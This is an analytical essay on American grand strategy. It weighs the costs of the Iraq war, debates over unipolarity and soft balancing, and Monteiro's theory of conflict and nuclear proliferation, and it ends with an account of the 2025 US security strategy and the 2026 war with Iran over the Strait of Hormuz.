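These gains are real, but Saddam did most of his killing before 2003, and an invasion could not save people who had died in the 1980s. The right comparison is between what happened after 2003 and what would have happened in the same years without an invasion. Haass wrote in *Revisiting America's War of Choice in Iraq* that the search for a consensus on the war's legacy was still unfinished after twenty years. A large part of the reason is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the war.

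Without the invasion, Iraq might have stayed poor, brutal and contained, as it was in 2002. In that case, nearly all the violent deaths after 2003 are attributable to the invasion. But Saddam might have escaped the sanctions and started another war, or died and left his sons to fight over the succession. Or Iraqis might have risen against him in 2011, as Syrians did against a similar dictatorship, and ended up in a similar civil war.

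A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that without an invasion there was a probability *q* of a civil war that killed 500,000 Iraqis, which is roughly the usual estimate for Syria, and that otherwise few would have died. The invasion then saved lives only if

*q* × 500,000 > 300,000,

or if *q* was above 60 percent. A defender has to believe that a catastrophe on this scale was more likely than not. That isn't absurd, because Saddam's Iraq had many of the same divisions as Syria. But al-Qaeda in Iraq, which the invasion created, later sent fighters into Syria and made that war worse, so Syria's death toll is not a clean guide to an Iraq that nobody had invaded.

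The same reasoning applies to money. If containing Saddam had cost $20 billion a year for another twenty years, the total would have been $400 billion, about a seventh of Crawford's estimate. Waiting would also have left the United States free to attack later if inspectors found Saddam rearming. This option was valuable because he might never have rearmed, though less so if he could have hidden the work.

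No one can be confident whether the invasion of Iraq did more good than harm, because no one knows what would have happened without it. But the deaths and spending are known at least roughly, while the largest benefits depend on whether it prevented disasters. A reasonable person can still think the invasion did more good than harm, but only by assuming that Iraq would have fared fairly badly without it.

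### An exception or a product of primacy

People who agree the war was a disaster still disagree about what it implies for the rest of American policy. As Stieb observes, scholars who attribute the invasion to fear after September 11 tend to see it as an understandable mistake and rarely call for major changes. Those who attribute it to the pursuit of dominance expect similar disasters until the United States gives up that pursuit.

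Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth (2012), in *Don't Come Home, America*, defend what they call deep engagement, which means keeping American forces and alliances in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East to reduce threats, support an open world economy and help states cooperate. They argue that these commitments keep regional rivals from arming against one another and give Washington influence over its allies. They find no good evidence that military spending at American levels slows economic growth, and they think allies have rarely dragged the United States into wars.

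*Don't Come Home, America* takes more seriously the objection that great military power tempts leaders to use it, but argues that the evidence for this "boils down to one case: Iraq". By its count, that war accounted for 67 percent of American casualties and 64 percent of the budget costs in all the wars the United States had fought since 1990. Many supporters of deep engagement, including Obama, opposed the war. The paper's conclusion calls forceful democracy promotion optional, not a defining feature of the strategy. Brooks and Wohlforth later called the more ambitious policy "deep engagement plus" and blamed it for most of the excesses after the Cold War, according to E-International Relations' review of their book *America Abroad*.

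Advocates of restraint, who want fewer alliances and a smaller military, think this separation is too convenient. At a forum held by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the political scientist Eugene Gholz pointed out that the Bush administration had justified the invasion mainly on security grounds, not to spread democracy. If the Middle East is a core region, and the United States must use force there to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and protect oil supplies, he asked, "how do you say no to the Iraq War?" A contributor to The American Interest's *Restraining Order* (2008) similarly complains that selective engagement, a more cautious version of the strategy that he once supported, offers many reasons for saying yes to a war.

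Brooks agreed at the forum that temptation was by far the strongest objection. He and Wohlforth would rely on prudent leaders and stronger domestic limits on the president's power to make war. Benjamin Friedman, a Cato researcher, replied that a strategy should allow for the possibility that the president "could be a schmuck". He wanted a smaller military partly because it would give presidents fewer chances to start needless wars. He accepted that the United States could afford deep engagement, but he saw this as the problem, because a country so rich could go on making mistakes for a long time.

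The record before 2003 supports Brooks and his colleagues' view that deep engagement did not require an invasion of Iraq. Bill Clinton kept the same alliances and the same forces in the Persian Gulf, and in 1998 he bombed Iraq but did not invade. But Gholz is right that the strategy supplied the reasons for an invasion, and the forces in the region made it easier to carry out. A reviewer of *America Abroad* for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, adds that the strategy worked well during the Cold War, when the United States had a rival to hold it back, but that the temptation to overreach was often too strong once that rival was gone.

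Calling Iraq an exception also does not remove it from the strategy's account. If deep engagement leads to one war like Iraq every twenty years, its average cost at Crawford's figure is

$2.89 trillion / 20 ≈ $145 billion a year,

or a little under 1 percent of American output in 2012. The strategy might still be worth it, since preventing even one war between great powers could save far more. But its defenders would have to include this cost along with the ordinary defense budget, just as an insurer includes rare disasters when setting its prices. The calculation also covers only what Americans paid. Brooks and his colleagues ask whether deep engagement serves the United States, and on that test most of the people who died in the war do not count.

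They noted that after Vietnam the United States avoided large ground wars for the rest of the Cold War, and they forecast that Iraq would have a similar effect. So far the forecast has held for invasions and occupations, but American leaders were still willing to start a war against a weaker state, Iran, in 2026. By April, a panel of restraint advocates in the Quincy Institute's *Grand Strategy Implications of Trump's Iran Debacle* (2026) was discussing whether the Iran war had damaged American power as badly as the Iraq war had.

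## How other states responded, and whether unipolarity breeds war

In 1993 Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne expected new great powers to restore the balance of power. Ten years later the United States invaded Iraq over the objections of several allies, but still no state was trying to match its military and no alliance had formed against it. Scholars disagree about why, and about whether a world with one great power is more or less peaceful than a world with two or more.

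### Why no military coalition formed

The simplest explanation for why other states did not balance against the United States is that its lead was too large. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, rejected the common view that unipolarity was fragile and prone to conflict. He expected no other state to match the United States in any of the main elements of power for decades. Balancing would therefore require large sacrifices from other governments and bring them American hostility, without changing who was strongest.

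Other states would have found it hard to counterbalance American military power. In 2006 it would have taken about ten states, each spending as much on its military as the next largest power, to outspend the United States, and most of the other large spenders were American allies. A coalition also gets less from its money than a single state does, because its members have to agree on a strategy and each would rather leave the expense to the others.

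Geography also made it harder for other states to balance against the United States. The United States lies between two oceans, while its possible challengers are neighbors of one another in Europe and Asia. A German, Russian or Chinese military build-up would have frightened the countries next door long before it worried Washington. The great coalitions of the past formed against states in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany.

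Wohlforth thought this would also keep the peace among the strongest states. None could hope to win a long contest with the United States, and if Washington took sides in a quarrel between others, the side it backed would almost certainly win. He saw American withdrawal as the main danger. Monteiro notes that this view closely resembles the Pentagon's leaked draft of 1992.

G. John Ikenberry put more weight on consent. In work published from the late 1990s, he argued that weaker states fear both domination and abandonment by a very strong state. The strong state can ease these fears by binding itself to rules and institutions. This limits how it can use its power, so it gives up some immediate gains. But other states then cooperate without being forced to, which makes its position easier to maintain and perhaps longer lasting. The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the institutions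 that govern trade and finance. Its open political system also let foreign governments anticipate its decisions and lobby against them.

Monteiro objects that these institutions date from the start of the Cold War, so they are evidence about American leadership and not about unipolarity in general. He is right, but this does not weaken Ikenberry's account of the American case. The United States fought over Kosovo and in Iraq without the Security Council's authority, which is a harder problem for Ikenberry. If consent depended on American restraint, the invasion of Iraq should have destroyed much of it, yet no ally left NATO.

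Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, proposes that the other major powers did not build up arms or alliances because none of them feared for its existence as a sovereign state. Monteiro attributes much of this security to nuclear weapons. A state that can answer an invasion with a nuclear strike does not need to match the United States in aircraft carriers to survive.

No single explanation fully accounts for every country's response. Monteiro's fits Russia and China, which had nuclear weapons and no American protection. Ikenberry's fits Germany and Japan better, because the United States protected them and they had no nuclear weapons. Wohlforth's applies to all four, but we can't tell from it whether they would have balanced against the United States if they had had the means.

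### Soft balancing and the Iraq war

Some scholars thought that states had already begun soft balancing, which means resisting a stronger state by diplomatic, legal or economic means rather than military opposition. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were using international institutions, economic policy and diplomatic arrangements to delay, frustrate and undermine American policies. He regarded this as an early stage and warned that arms buildups and alliances might follow if the Bush administration kept pursuing aggressive unilateral policies. He urged the administration to renounce the systematic use of preventive war.

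Pape's main case was French, German and Russian opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. All three governments had relations with Washington to protect, and they coordinated their resistance. The German commentator Josef Joffe said their purpose was "to contain and constrain American power", not to save Saddam Hussein.

In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) replied that states obstruct one another all the time. They argued that an action counts as balancing only if it responds to American power itself, so that the state would not have taken it if the United States had been weaker. They found more ordinary motives for each country's behavior.

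Germany opposed the Iraq war for electoral reasons. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls in the summer of 2002 and needed left-wing voters who had long opposed war. On August 26, Dick Cheney called for preventive war and questioned the value of going through the United Nations. Schröder relaunched his campaign around the issue and later said that Germany would not support an attack even if the Security Council authorized it.

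Russia had money at stake in Iraq. Saddam had promised the oil company Lukoil a contract worth about $12 billion, and Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion. Vladimir Putin avoided committing himself for months, then let France and Germany lead the opposition while he continued to cooperate with Washington on intelligence and Afghanistan.

Some scholars also counted Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory as soft balancing, but the Turkish government had agreed to let them in. The plan failed in parliament, where more members voted for it than against it, because 19 abstentions left it three votes short of a majority of those present.

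The French case comes closest to Pape's theory, because President Jacques Chirac said openly that he wanted a multipolar world. Yet in late 2002 his government prepared to join the invasion if Iraq defied the inspectors. It readied an aircraft carrier and discussed sending 15,000 troops. After Chirac learned in January 2003 that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found, French officials suggested that the Americans skip a second Security Council resolution, in which case France would voice disapproval but stand aside. Bush refused because Tony Blair needed a resolution for domestic reasons. Chirac had therefore tried to avoid the campaign against the resolution, which became the most dramatic part of the dispute.

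Brooks and Wohlforth find that France wanted to protect the standing of the Security Council, where its veto gave it some influence over when the United States used force. They call this bargaining rather than balancing. A state that balances fears the United States and should relax if American power declines, whereas a state that bargains wants a say in how Washington handles a third party, such as Iraq or al-Qaeda, and might want stronger forces of its own if the Americans withdrew. The European Union's plan for a 60,000-strong reaction force fits the description of bargaining. European officials mainly worried that the United States would not help in the next Balkan war, although analysts had called the plan soft balancing.

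Their account is convincing on Germany, Russia and Turkey but less so on France, because France would have had little need for leverage over American decisions if the United States had been an ordinary power. But later events count against Pape. France and Germany were repairing relations with Bush within two years, and in 2009 France rejoined NATO's military command, which it had left in the 1960s. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander had predicted as much in *Waiting for Balancing*, arguing that American policy after September 11 threatened only a few governments and that most others had no reason to resist it.

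### Monteiro's theory of conflict

Monteiro's theory is about those few governments. Wohlforth had written mainly about the strongest states, but Monteiro asked what happens to weak states when there is only one great power.

He sorts states by what their armed forces can do. A great power can defend itself against anyone and also fight sustained campaigns in other regions. A major power can only defend itself, and a minor power can't be sure of doing even that against the strongest state. In practice, he treats every nuclear-armed state other than the United States as a major power. He accepts that this awkwardly puts North Korea in the same category as China, and Japan in the same category as the island of Nauru.

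During the Cold War, a minor power at odds with one superpower could seek protection from the other, but under unipolarity there is no second superpower to turn to. "We don't have a patron anymore," Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the Gulf War.

Most minor powers accommodate the unipole. A few do not, often because the unipole protects a local rival, so the existing order is worth little to them. Monteiro calls these states recalcitrant minor powers, and their position "extreme self-help". They can't be certain what the unipole intends, and neither they nor any ally can deter it. They therefore strengthen their defenses, prepare to fight by unconventional means, and seek nuclear weapons if they can.

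The unipole has good reasons to stop minor powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. It could hardly coerce or overthrow a government that had them, and that government's neighbors might start arming too. So it demands that the minor power disarm. The minor power would probably lose a war, but disarming would certainly leave it exposed, so it may choose to risk fighting. A preventive war can therefore break out even if the unipole only wanted to keep things as they were.

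Uncertainty can also lead to war when a minor power tests how much the unipole will tolerate. Monteiro argues that the Gulf War began this way, because Saddam expected the United States to accept his seizure of Kuwait, and that Serbia's leaders made a similar mistake about Kosovo.

How often the unipole fights depends on its strategy. Under what Monteiro calls defensive dominance, it protects existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of these in its own favor, as the United States did in the Middle East after September 11. Both strategies lead to wars with minor powers that defy it. The unipole could avoid these wars by disengaging, but it would have to withdraw completely from every region. If it kept forces in even one, weak states elsewhere would still worry about it. Disengagement would also leave other states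 freer to fight one another.

Monteiro expects a new unipole to choose dominance. It inherits alliances from the earlier period, and with no rival to stop it, it may be tempted to remake the system. Each war it fights gives other states that resist it more reason to arm, and while its forces are busy, other states may take the chance to fight. His example is the short 1999 war between India and Pakistan, which began during the bombing of Serbia. The example is weak evidence, since Pakistan's officers had drawn up such plans years before.

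### Counting the wars

Monteiro supports the theory with a comparison across two centuries. He takes his list of wars between states from the Correlates of War project, a dataset many political scientists use, and decides for himself which states were great powers in each period. His unit is the great-power year, meaning one great power in one year. The last row of the table recalculates his figures by calendar year.

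| | Several great powers, 1816 to 1945 | Two, 1946 to 1989 | One, 1990 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18 percent | 16 percent | 59 percent |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The United States was at war in 13 of the years from 1991 to 2011: 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo), and 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan and Iraq). Those 13 years make up more than a quarter of all the years it had spent at war since 1776.

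The rise from 16 to 59 percent of years at war exaggerates the change in American behavior, because the earlier figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union. American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, a total of 13 of the 44 Cold War years. The American share therefore roughly doubled, from 30 to 59 percent.

Dividing by great-power years also makes the era of several great powers look calmer than it was. A war every four years produces a low rate when it is averaged over six or seven states. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were more frequent before 1945 than after 1990, and rarest during the Cold War.

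Monteiro also counts the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as continuations of wars between states, and this third choice matters more. American forces fought another government's army in only four years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), or 18 percent of the period, the same share as for the great powers before 1945. So the theory would have to explain why the United States stayed so long in the countries it invaded, as well as why it invaded them.

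### Wohlforth's criticisms and Monteiro's answers

In a generally admiring review, Wohlforth (2012) argued that Monteiro's theory fits poorly with the counterinsurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq, which caused well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. The theory is about threatened governments that arm themselves, but both countries soon had internationally recognized governments that accepted American help against insurgents. Wohlforth also found it hard to connect the theory to Kosovo, or to what the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the White House did in 2001.

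He also wanted more comparison with other periods. If minor powers suffer from having no great-power ally, they should have been safer in periods when they could find one. But great powers have often failed to honor their guarantees, and rival superpowers made many local wars longer and deadlier by supplying both sides.

Wohlforth objected most sharply to the claim that unipolarity is not peaceful. He wrote that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system began in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, or the chance that any one person would die in organized violence. He called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Joshua Busby, a political scientist, made the same point more gently in *Get Real! Chicago IR guys out in force* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), noting that the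 theory is about the whole system but the measure covers only one country. He suspected that domestic politics, in the United States and in the states it fought, explained more than the distribution of power did.

Monteiro did not answer Wohlforth's review directly, but he responded to similar criticisms in an exchange with Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) about his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. He no longer compared periods, writing that wars are too rare to establish that one kind of system is more warlike than another. He wanted only to show that unipolarity is not clearly a force for peace. This was a retreat from his 2011 claim that unipolarity was the most conflict-prone system by at least two important criteria. In *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, Monteiro (2014) had already granted that overall conflict was fairly low but American military activity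 was unusually high, a view Wohlforth shares.

He also accepted that the theory does not cover terrorist groups unless they capture a state, which largely concedes that it does not explain the war in Afghanistan. In 2015 he claimed that the struggle over nuclear weapons accounted for one of the major American wars, the invasion of Iraq.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist then at Tufts University, questioned the mechanism itself. He argued that weak states have always wanted nuclear weapons when they face a strong enemy, and that both superpowers fought minor powers during the Cold War, partly because any local defeat might help their rival. A unipole has no rival, so it has less reason to care what a weak state does.

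Monteiro replied that the lack of a sponsor makes an old problem worse. It makes nuclear weapons more valuable to the weak state, and it makes war cheaper for the strong one, because nobody else is likely to join in. The second effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a war with a minor power costs *C*, and that there is a probability *r* that another great power intervenes, at a further cost *D*. The expected cost is

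*C* + *r* × *D*.

If *C* is 5, *D* is 5,000 and *r* is only 1 percent, the expected cost is 55, eleven times what it would be without a sponsor. In the earlier example of preventive war, the weapons would cost the stronger state 50. An expected cost of 55 would therefore rule out an attack however strong the suspicion, whereas at a cost of 5, a 10 percent suspicion would justify one.

Beckley's point has the opposite effect because it lowers the 50. If a hostile weapons program matters less when no great rival backs it, the unipole gains less by destroying it. Which effect is stronger depends on what leaders believe they stand to lose, and September 11 changed that belief without changing the distribution of power. For this reason, Jeffrey Taliaferro, also of Tufts, argued that the theory needs to include domestic politics and beliefs. Monteiro agreed that others could usefully add them.

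Wohlforth thinks the American wars were "permitted but not dictated" by unipolarity, which is close to what the evidence on Iraq supports. His view allows that the United States could learn from its wars, as it did after Vietnam, whereas Monteiro expected the wars to continue as long as American preponderance did. The decision to attack Iran in 2026 fits Monteiro's forecast better.

### North Korea, Libya and Iran

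If Monteiro is right, states hostile to the United States should try hard to get nuclear weapons, and those that succeed should be safer. North Korea is his best example. Its program goes back to the 1960s, and through the 1990s it avoided any open move toward a bomb that might have provoked an attack. In 2002, George W. Bush named it as part of an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. North Korea tested one in 2006, and the United States has not attacked the country.

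The United States has not attacked North Korea since the North's first nuclear test, but it had not attacked in the half century before the test either. The North's artillery could already devastate Seoul, and the North had had a treaty alliance with China since 1961. North Korea therefore shows that a government can deter the United States, but not that the North needed nuclear weapons to do so.

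Libya did the opposite and gave up its nuclear program, and NATO's part in overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 seemed to show the danger of disarming. North Korean officials said publicly that year that Libya had been tricked. Libya's program was primitive, with much of the equipment still in crates, and might not have produced a weapon by 2011 even if Gaddafi had kept it, which makes the lesson less certain. But disarming plainly gave him no lasting protection, and other governments can learn from that without knowing the details of his program.

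Iran never built a bomb, but it renewed its nuclear effort after the Cold War. Monteiro attributes this to a new supreme leader, the discovery of Iraq's secret program and, above all, the growing American presence in the Persian Gulf, and he argues that Iran accelerated its program after 2002. But in 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the fall of 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, though it later went ahead with enriching uranium. Iran apparently became more cautious when the American threat seemed greatest.

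In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran's program was advanced enough to alarm its enemies, but it had no weapon to deter them. In Monteiro's theory, this is the most dangerous position for a state.

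The strongest evidence against a general rush for nuclear weapons is that few governments have tried to get them. Beckley calls it "an inconvenient fact" that no state had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991, and notes that all of Monteiro's recalcitrant states began theirs during the Cold War. Monteiro answers that most hostile minor powers already had programs when the Cold War ended, so few were left to begin one. Syria may be an exception to Beckley's claim, since it secretly built a reactor with North Korean help. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007. But South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

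Hostility to Washington does not always lead a state to seek nuclear weapons. Monteiro concedes that Cuba and Venezuela never seriously tried, and argues that they were too close to the United States to risk it. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because fear of the United States can then explain both why a state seeks nuclear weapons and why it doesn't. The cases support the narrower claim that American power makes nuclear weapons more valuable to a hostile government but also makes the years spent getting them more dangerous, and that governments have judged that risk differently.

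### Whether unipolarity is over

Scholars who once argued over how long unipolarity would last now argue over whether it has already ended. In the 2015 exchange, Layne argued that China was already a great power because it could defend itself and had an economy to rival America's. Monteiro replied that a great power must also be able to fight sustained campaigns far from home. When the United States decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq, American officials did not have to consider what the Chinese military would do. Monteiro thought that even pessimists about American power expected China to need at least twenty years to match the United States' ability to fight such campaigns.

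Monteiro did not think this gap was sure to last. In his theory, a nuclear-armed rising power has no need to challenge the unipole worldwide as long as the unipole accepts its economic growth and does not try to change the order in its region. Beckley doubted that China would be so easily satisfied, because it wanted control of Taiwan and disputed islands and had raised its defense budget by 170 percent in a decade. Monteiro answered that these were regional aims. In 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced computer chips, partly to slow its technological and military progress. The United States therefore no longer meets Monteiro's condition of accepting China's economic growth, and by his reasoning China now has a motive to build forces that can operate worldwide.

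Brooks and Wohlforth restated the case for unipolarity in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. They accepted that the American lead had shrunk, and called the world's condition "partial" unipolarity, in contrast to the "total" unipolarity of the 1990s. China could now make war near its own coast very dangerous for American forces. But the United States was still the only country able to command the sea, air and space across the globe, and its firms led in the most advanced technologies, which are hard to copy. No third state came close to either country, so they thought it was wrong to call the world multipolar.

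A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate about an essay on unipolarity, objected that a country doesn't need the best technology to influence major decisions, only technology that is "good enough". China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s but had since become a major chip producer. The critic doubted that the American technological lead would decide a war between the two countries. In 2024 the political scientist Jennifer Lind compared China with past great powers, many of which had been far weaker than the leading state of their day. She concluded that China qualified as a great power by that standard and that the world was bipolar again.

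Much of the dispute over whether the world is still unipolar is about definitions. Lind and Layne ask whether China is strong enough that the United States must plan around it, and it clearly is. Brooks, Wohlforth and Monteiro ask whether any other state can do what the United States does outside its own region, and no other state can yet. The first question matters more to Taiwan and Japan, and the second matters more to states in the Middle East or Africa.

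Monteiro's theory focuses on whether a weak state threatened by Washington can find a protector. Syria found one in 2015, when Russia sent aircraft to save Bashar al-Assad's government from rebels, some of whom the United States was arming. American forces later struck Assad's military twice, in 2017 and 2018, but the strikes were brief and took care to avoid the Russians. By December 2024, Russia's forces were tied down in Ukraine and could not keep protecting Assad, and rebels drove him out. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, neither Russia nor China went to war to defend it.

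## The 2025 rejection of global domination and the 2026 war on Iran

Critics had argued since 1992 that the United States was trying to do too much in the world. In November 2025 Donald Trump's administration officially agreed with them. Three months later it went to war with Iran. It expected to finish within five weeks, but the war was still going on in early December 2026.

### What the 2025 strategy rejected and what it kept

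The Trump White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says that foreign policy elites convinced themselves after the Cold War that permanent American domination of the entire world was good for the country. It calls this a "fundamentally undesirable and impossible goal". It says the elites overestimated how long Americans would carry burdens that had no visible connection to their own interests. It also says they thought the country could pay for both a large welfare state and a large military, and that they let allies shift the cost of their defense onto Americans.

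The complaint about cost resembles Paul Kennedy's 1987 warning about commitments that exceed what an economy can support. Stephen Wertheim made an argument similar to the complaint about public patience, which was that Americans accepted primacy because it required little of them.

The White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, but said in the same sentence that the country must keep others from dominating the world and, in some cases, a region. Pentagon planners had set almost the same aim in the leaked 1992 draft.

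The White House also still wanted the world's most powerful military, its strongest economy, and American technology and standards that "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It wanted enough military superiority to deter a war over Taiwan. It claimed preeminence in the Western Hemisphere, where it would stop outside powers from basing forces or owning strategic assets. The administration had therefore stopped seeking global hegemony, but it still sought primacy in the world and something close to hegemony in its own hemisphere.

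The White House set a "high bar" for intervening in other countries and promised not to impose democracy on them. In the Middle East, it wanted to keep the Strait of Hormuz open and Gulf energy out of enemy hands "without decades of fruitless 'nation-building' wars". This policy ruled out another occupation like the one in Iraq, but not an air war.

Trump's officials had also noticed two dangers that they would soon face. They wrote that recent conflicts had shown that drones and missiles cost far less than the systems needed to stop them. They also warned that a hostile power might close and reopen a vital sea lane at will, though they were thinking of China and the South China Sea. They described Iran as "greatly weakened".

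### Two quick successes

That description rested on the events of June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran answered with a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. The White House wrote that the American strikes had "significantly degraded" Iran's nuclear program and listed peace between Israel and Iran among Trump's achievements.

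In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The operation was quick and provoked little retaliation, but it achieved less than it appeared to because it left most of Maduro's government in place.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Trump said he meant to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from building a nuclear weapon, and he told Iranians that their government would be theirs to take once the bombing ended. He hoped for regime change but did not send an army to bring it about.

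### Four to five weeks

The next day Trump told the *New York Times* that the war would last "four to five weeks" and that "it won't be difficult". A week later he expected it to end "very soon". *The American Military's Coming Marathon* (Mahnken, 2026) contrasts these forecasts with what followed: more than a month of bombing, a shaky ceasefire, and continuing strikes by both sides.

The forecast was nearly right for the first round of bombing. The administration announced a ceasefire on April 7, about five and a half weeks after the war began. But Iran had not surrendered, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas.

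| Date in 2026 | Weeks since the war began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 0 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March | 0 to 4 | Iran closes the strait |
| April 7 | 5 | Ceasefire |
| April 13 | 6 | The United States begins a naval blockade of Iran |
| June 15 | 15 | Trump announces a signed agreement to end the war |
| June 18 | 16 | The United States pauses the blockade |
| July 13 | 19 | The blockade resumes |
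| November 3 | 35 | Republicans lose heavily in the midterm elections |
| December 3 | 40 | Trump praises the blockade, and the strait remains closed |

The June agreement, a 14-point memorandum, called for the United States to lift its blockade of Iranian ports, Iran to reopen the strait, and the two governments to negotiate over the next 60 days. Trump was under pressure at home and abroad when he signed it, according to The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). The agreement lasted less than a month, and by mid-July Iranian missiles were again hitting tankers near the strait and American forces were widening their strikes (Schuler, *Iranian Missile Attacks Hit Three More Tankers as U.S. Expands Strikes*, 2026).

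In early December each side was still blockading the other. On December 3 Trump said the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" without even using major force. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, replied that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to sanctions and a guarantee against further attacks. Both statements appear in Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. By then the war, which Trump had forecast would take four to five weeks, had lasted forty weeks.

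### How Iran closed the strait

Iran closed the strait without needing a strong navy. Monica Duffy Toft, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, explains that a few strikes with cheap drones were enough at first. Insurers and shipping companies judged the passage unsafe, and tanker traffic fell to zero. The Iranian government then let some Turkish, Indian and Saudi ships through, which gave those countries' governments a reason to stay on good terms with Iran.

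The method works because a shipowner cares about average losses. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million. If the chance of losing them on one voyage is 1 percent, the average loss is

0.01 × $200 million = $2 million per voyage,

before anyone considers the crew. Iran can therefore stop most traffic while missing most ships. The United States has to make nearly every voyage safe to restore it.

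American officials found a partial solution in which smaller tankers cross close to the Omani coast with their tracking systems switched off, then transfer their oil to larger ships outside the strait. Iran responded by attacking this route more often. The United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations Centre, which collects reports from ships, counted 53 incidents from March to September, 31 in October, and about 19 in the first 18 days of November, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). On November 8, Iran also struck an Omani island that has radar and communications equipment.

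The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, had confirmed at least 150 attacks across the whole region by December 2. Three oil tankers had sunk around the start of that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz*. The tracking service MarineTraffic recorded 107 crossings of the strait in the last week of November, down from 131 the week before. Roughly that many ships used to cross in a single day. The true number was somewhat higher because the service can't easily count ships that have turned off their trackers.

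The two blockades fit Barry Posen's 2003 distinction between the commons and the contested zones. The United States can stop Iranian ships in open water because nobody can challenge its navy there, while Iran can use mines, drones and missiles to stop other countries' ships in a narrow channel beside its coast. Posen thought Iran might master this kind of fighting within a decade, so the danger was foreseeable.

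But officials expected little disruption. Before the war, Energy Secretary Chris Wright dismissed concerns about oil because prices had barely moved in June 2025. Iran had left the strait open then, so those prices were no guide to what would happen if it closed. According to Toft, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who opposes Trump, said after a closed briefing that officials had neither planned for a closure nor worked out how to reopen the strait safely. Events since then have supported his account.

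### The cost so far

The Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost has almost doubled since April. *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the estimate rose from $25 billion late that month to $29 billion on May 12, and that a Pentagon official attributed much of the increase to a better estimate for repairing and replacing equipment. It passed $47 billion in October, according to *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (Al-Monitor, 2026), and reached $48.3 billion by November 13. Skeptics had already suggested in April that the true figure was close to $50 billion.

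The total covers military operations and replacing equipment and munitions, but not the damage Iran did to American bases. In ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites estimates that one attack on the Navy's regional headquarters in Bahrain caused at least $400 million in damage. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, could not give a full assessment because the site was still too dangerous to inspect.

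Cao did confirm that the blockade costs about $32.5 million a day. By November 13 it had been in force for 189 days, so at that rate it had cost

189 × $32.5 million ≈ $6.1 billion.

Keeping it up for a year would cost about $12 billion. The official total is about a sixtieth of Neta Crawford's $2.89 trillion for Iraq and Syria, though her figure covers twenty years and includes future care for veterans. The official total is also close to the $50 billion to $60 billion that Mitch Daniels forecast in 2002 for the war in Iraq. His forecast was far too low, which is a reason not to treat an early figure as final.

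Munitions may constrain the United States more than money does. American aircraft used more than 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours of the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. By June the United States was running low on several critical missiles. Congress can approve more money in a day, but factories need much longer to replace advanced missiles. Until they do, the country has fewer available for a war over Taiwan, the conflict the White House most wants to deter.

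The Pentagon's estimate also excludes the war's deaths and wider economic damage. Thousands of people had died by mid-June. Analysts have called the closing of the strait the biggest energy crisis since the oil embargo of the 1970s. The American government released millions of barrels from its emergency oil reserve, and by September 1 the reserve was at its lowest level in 44 years, according to ABC News' *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026). Few American soldiers died in the air war compared with the war in Iraq, but voters still faced higher prices. The war and its economic effects contributed to the Republican defeat in November, so Democrats will control Congress from January.

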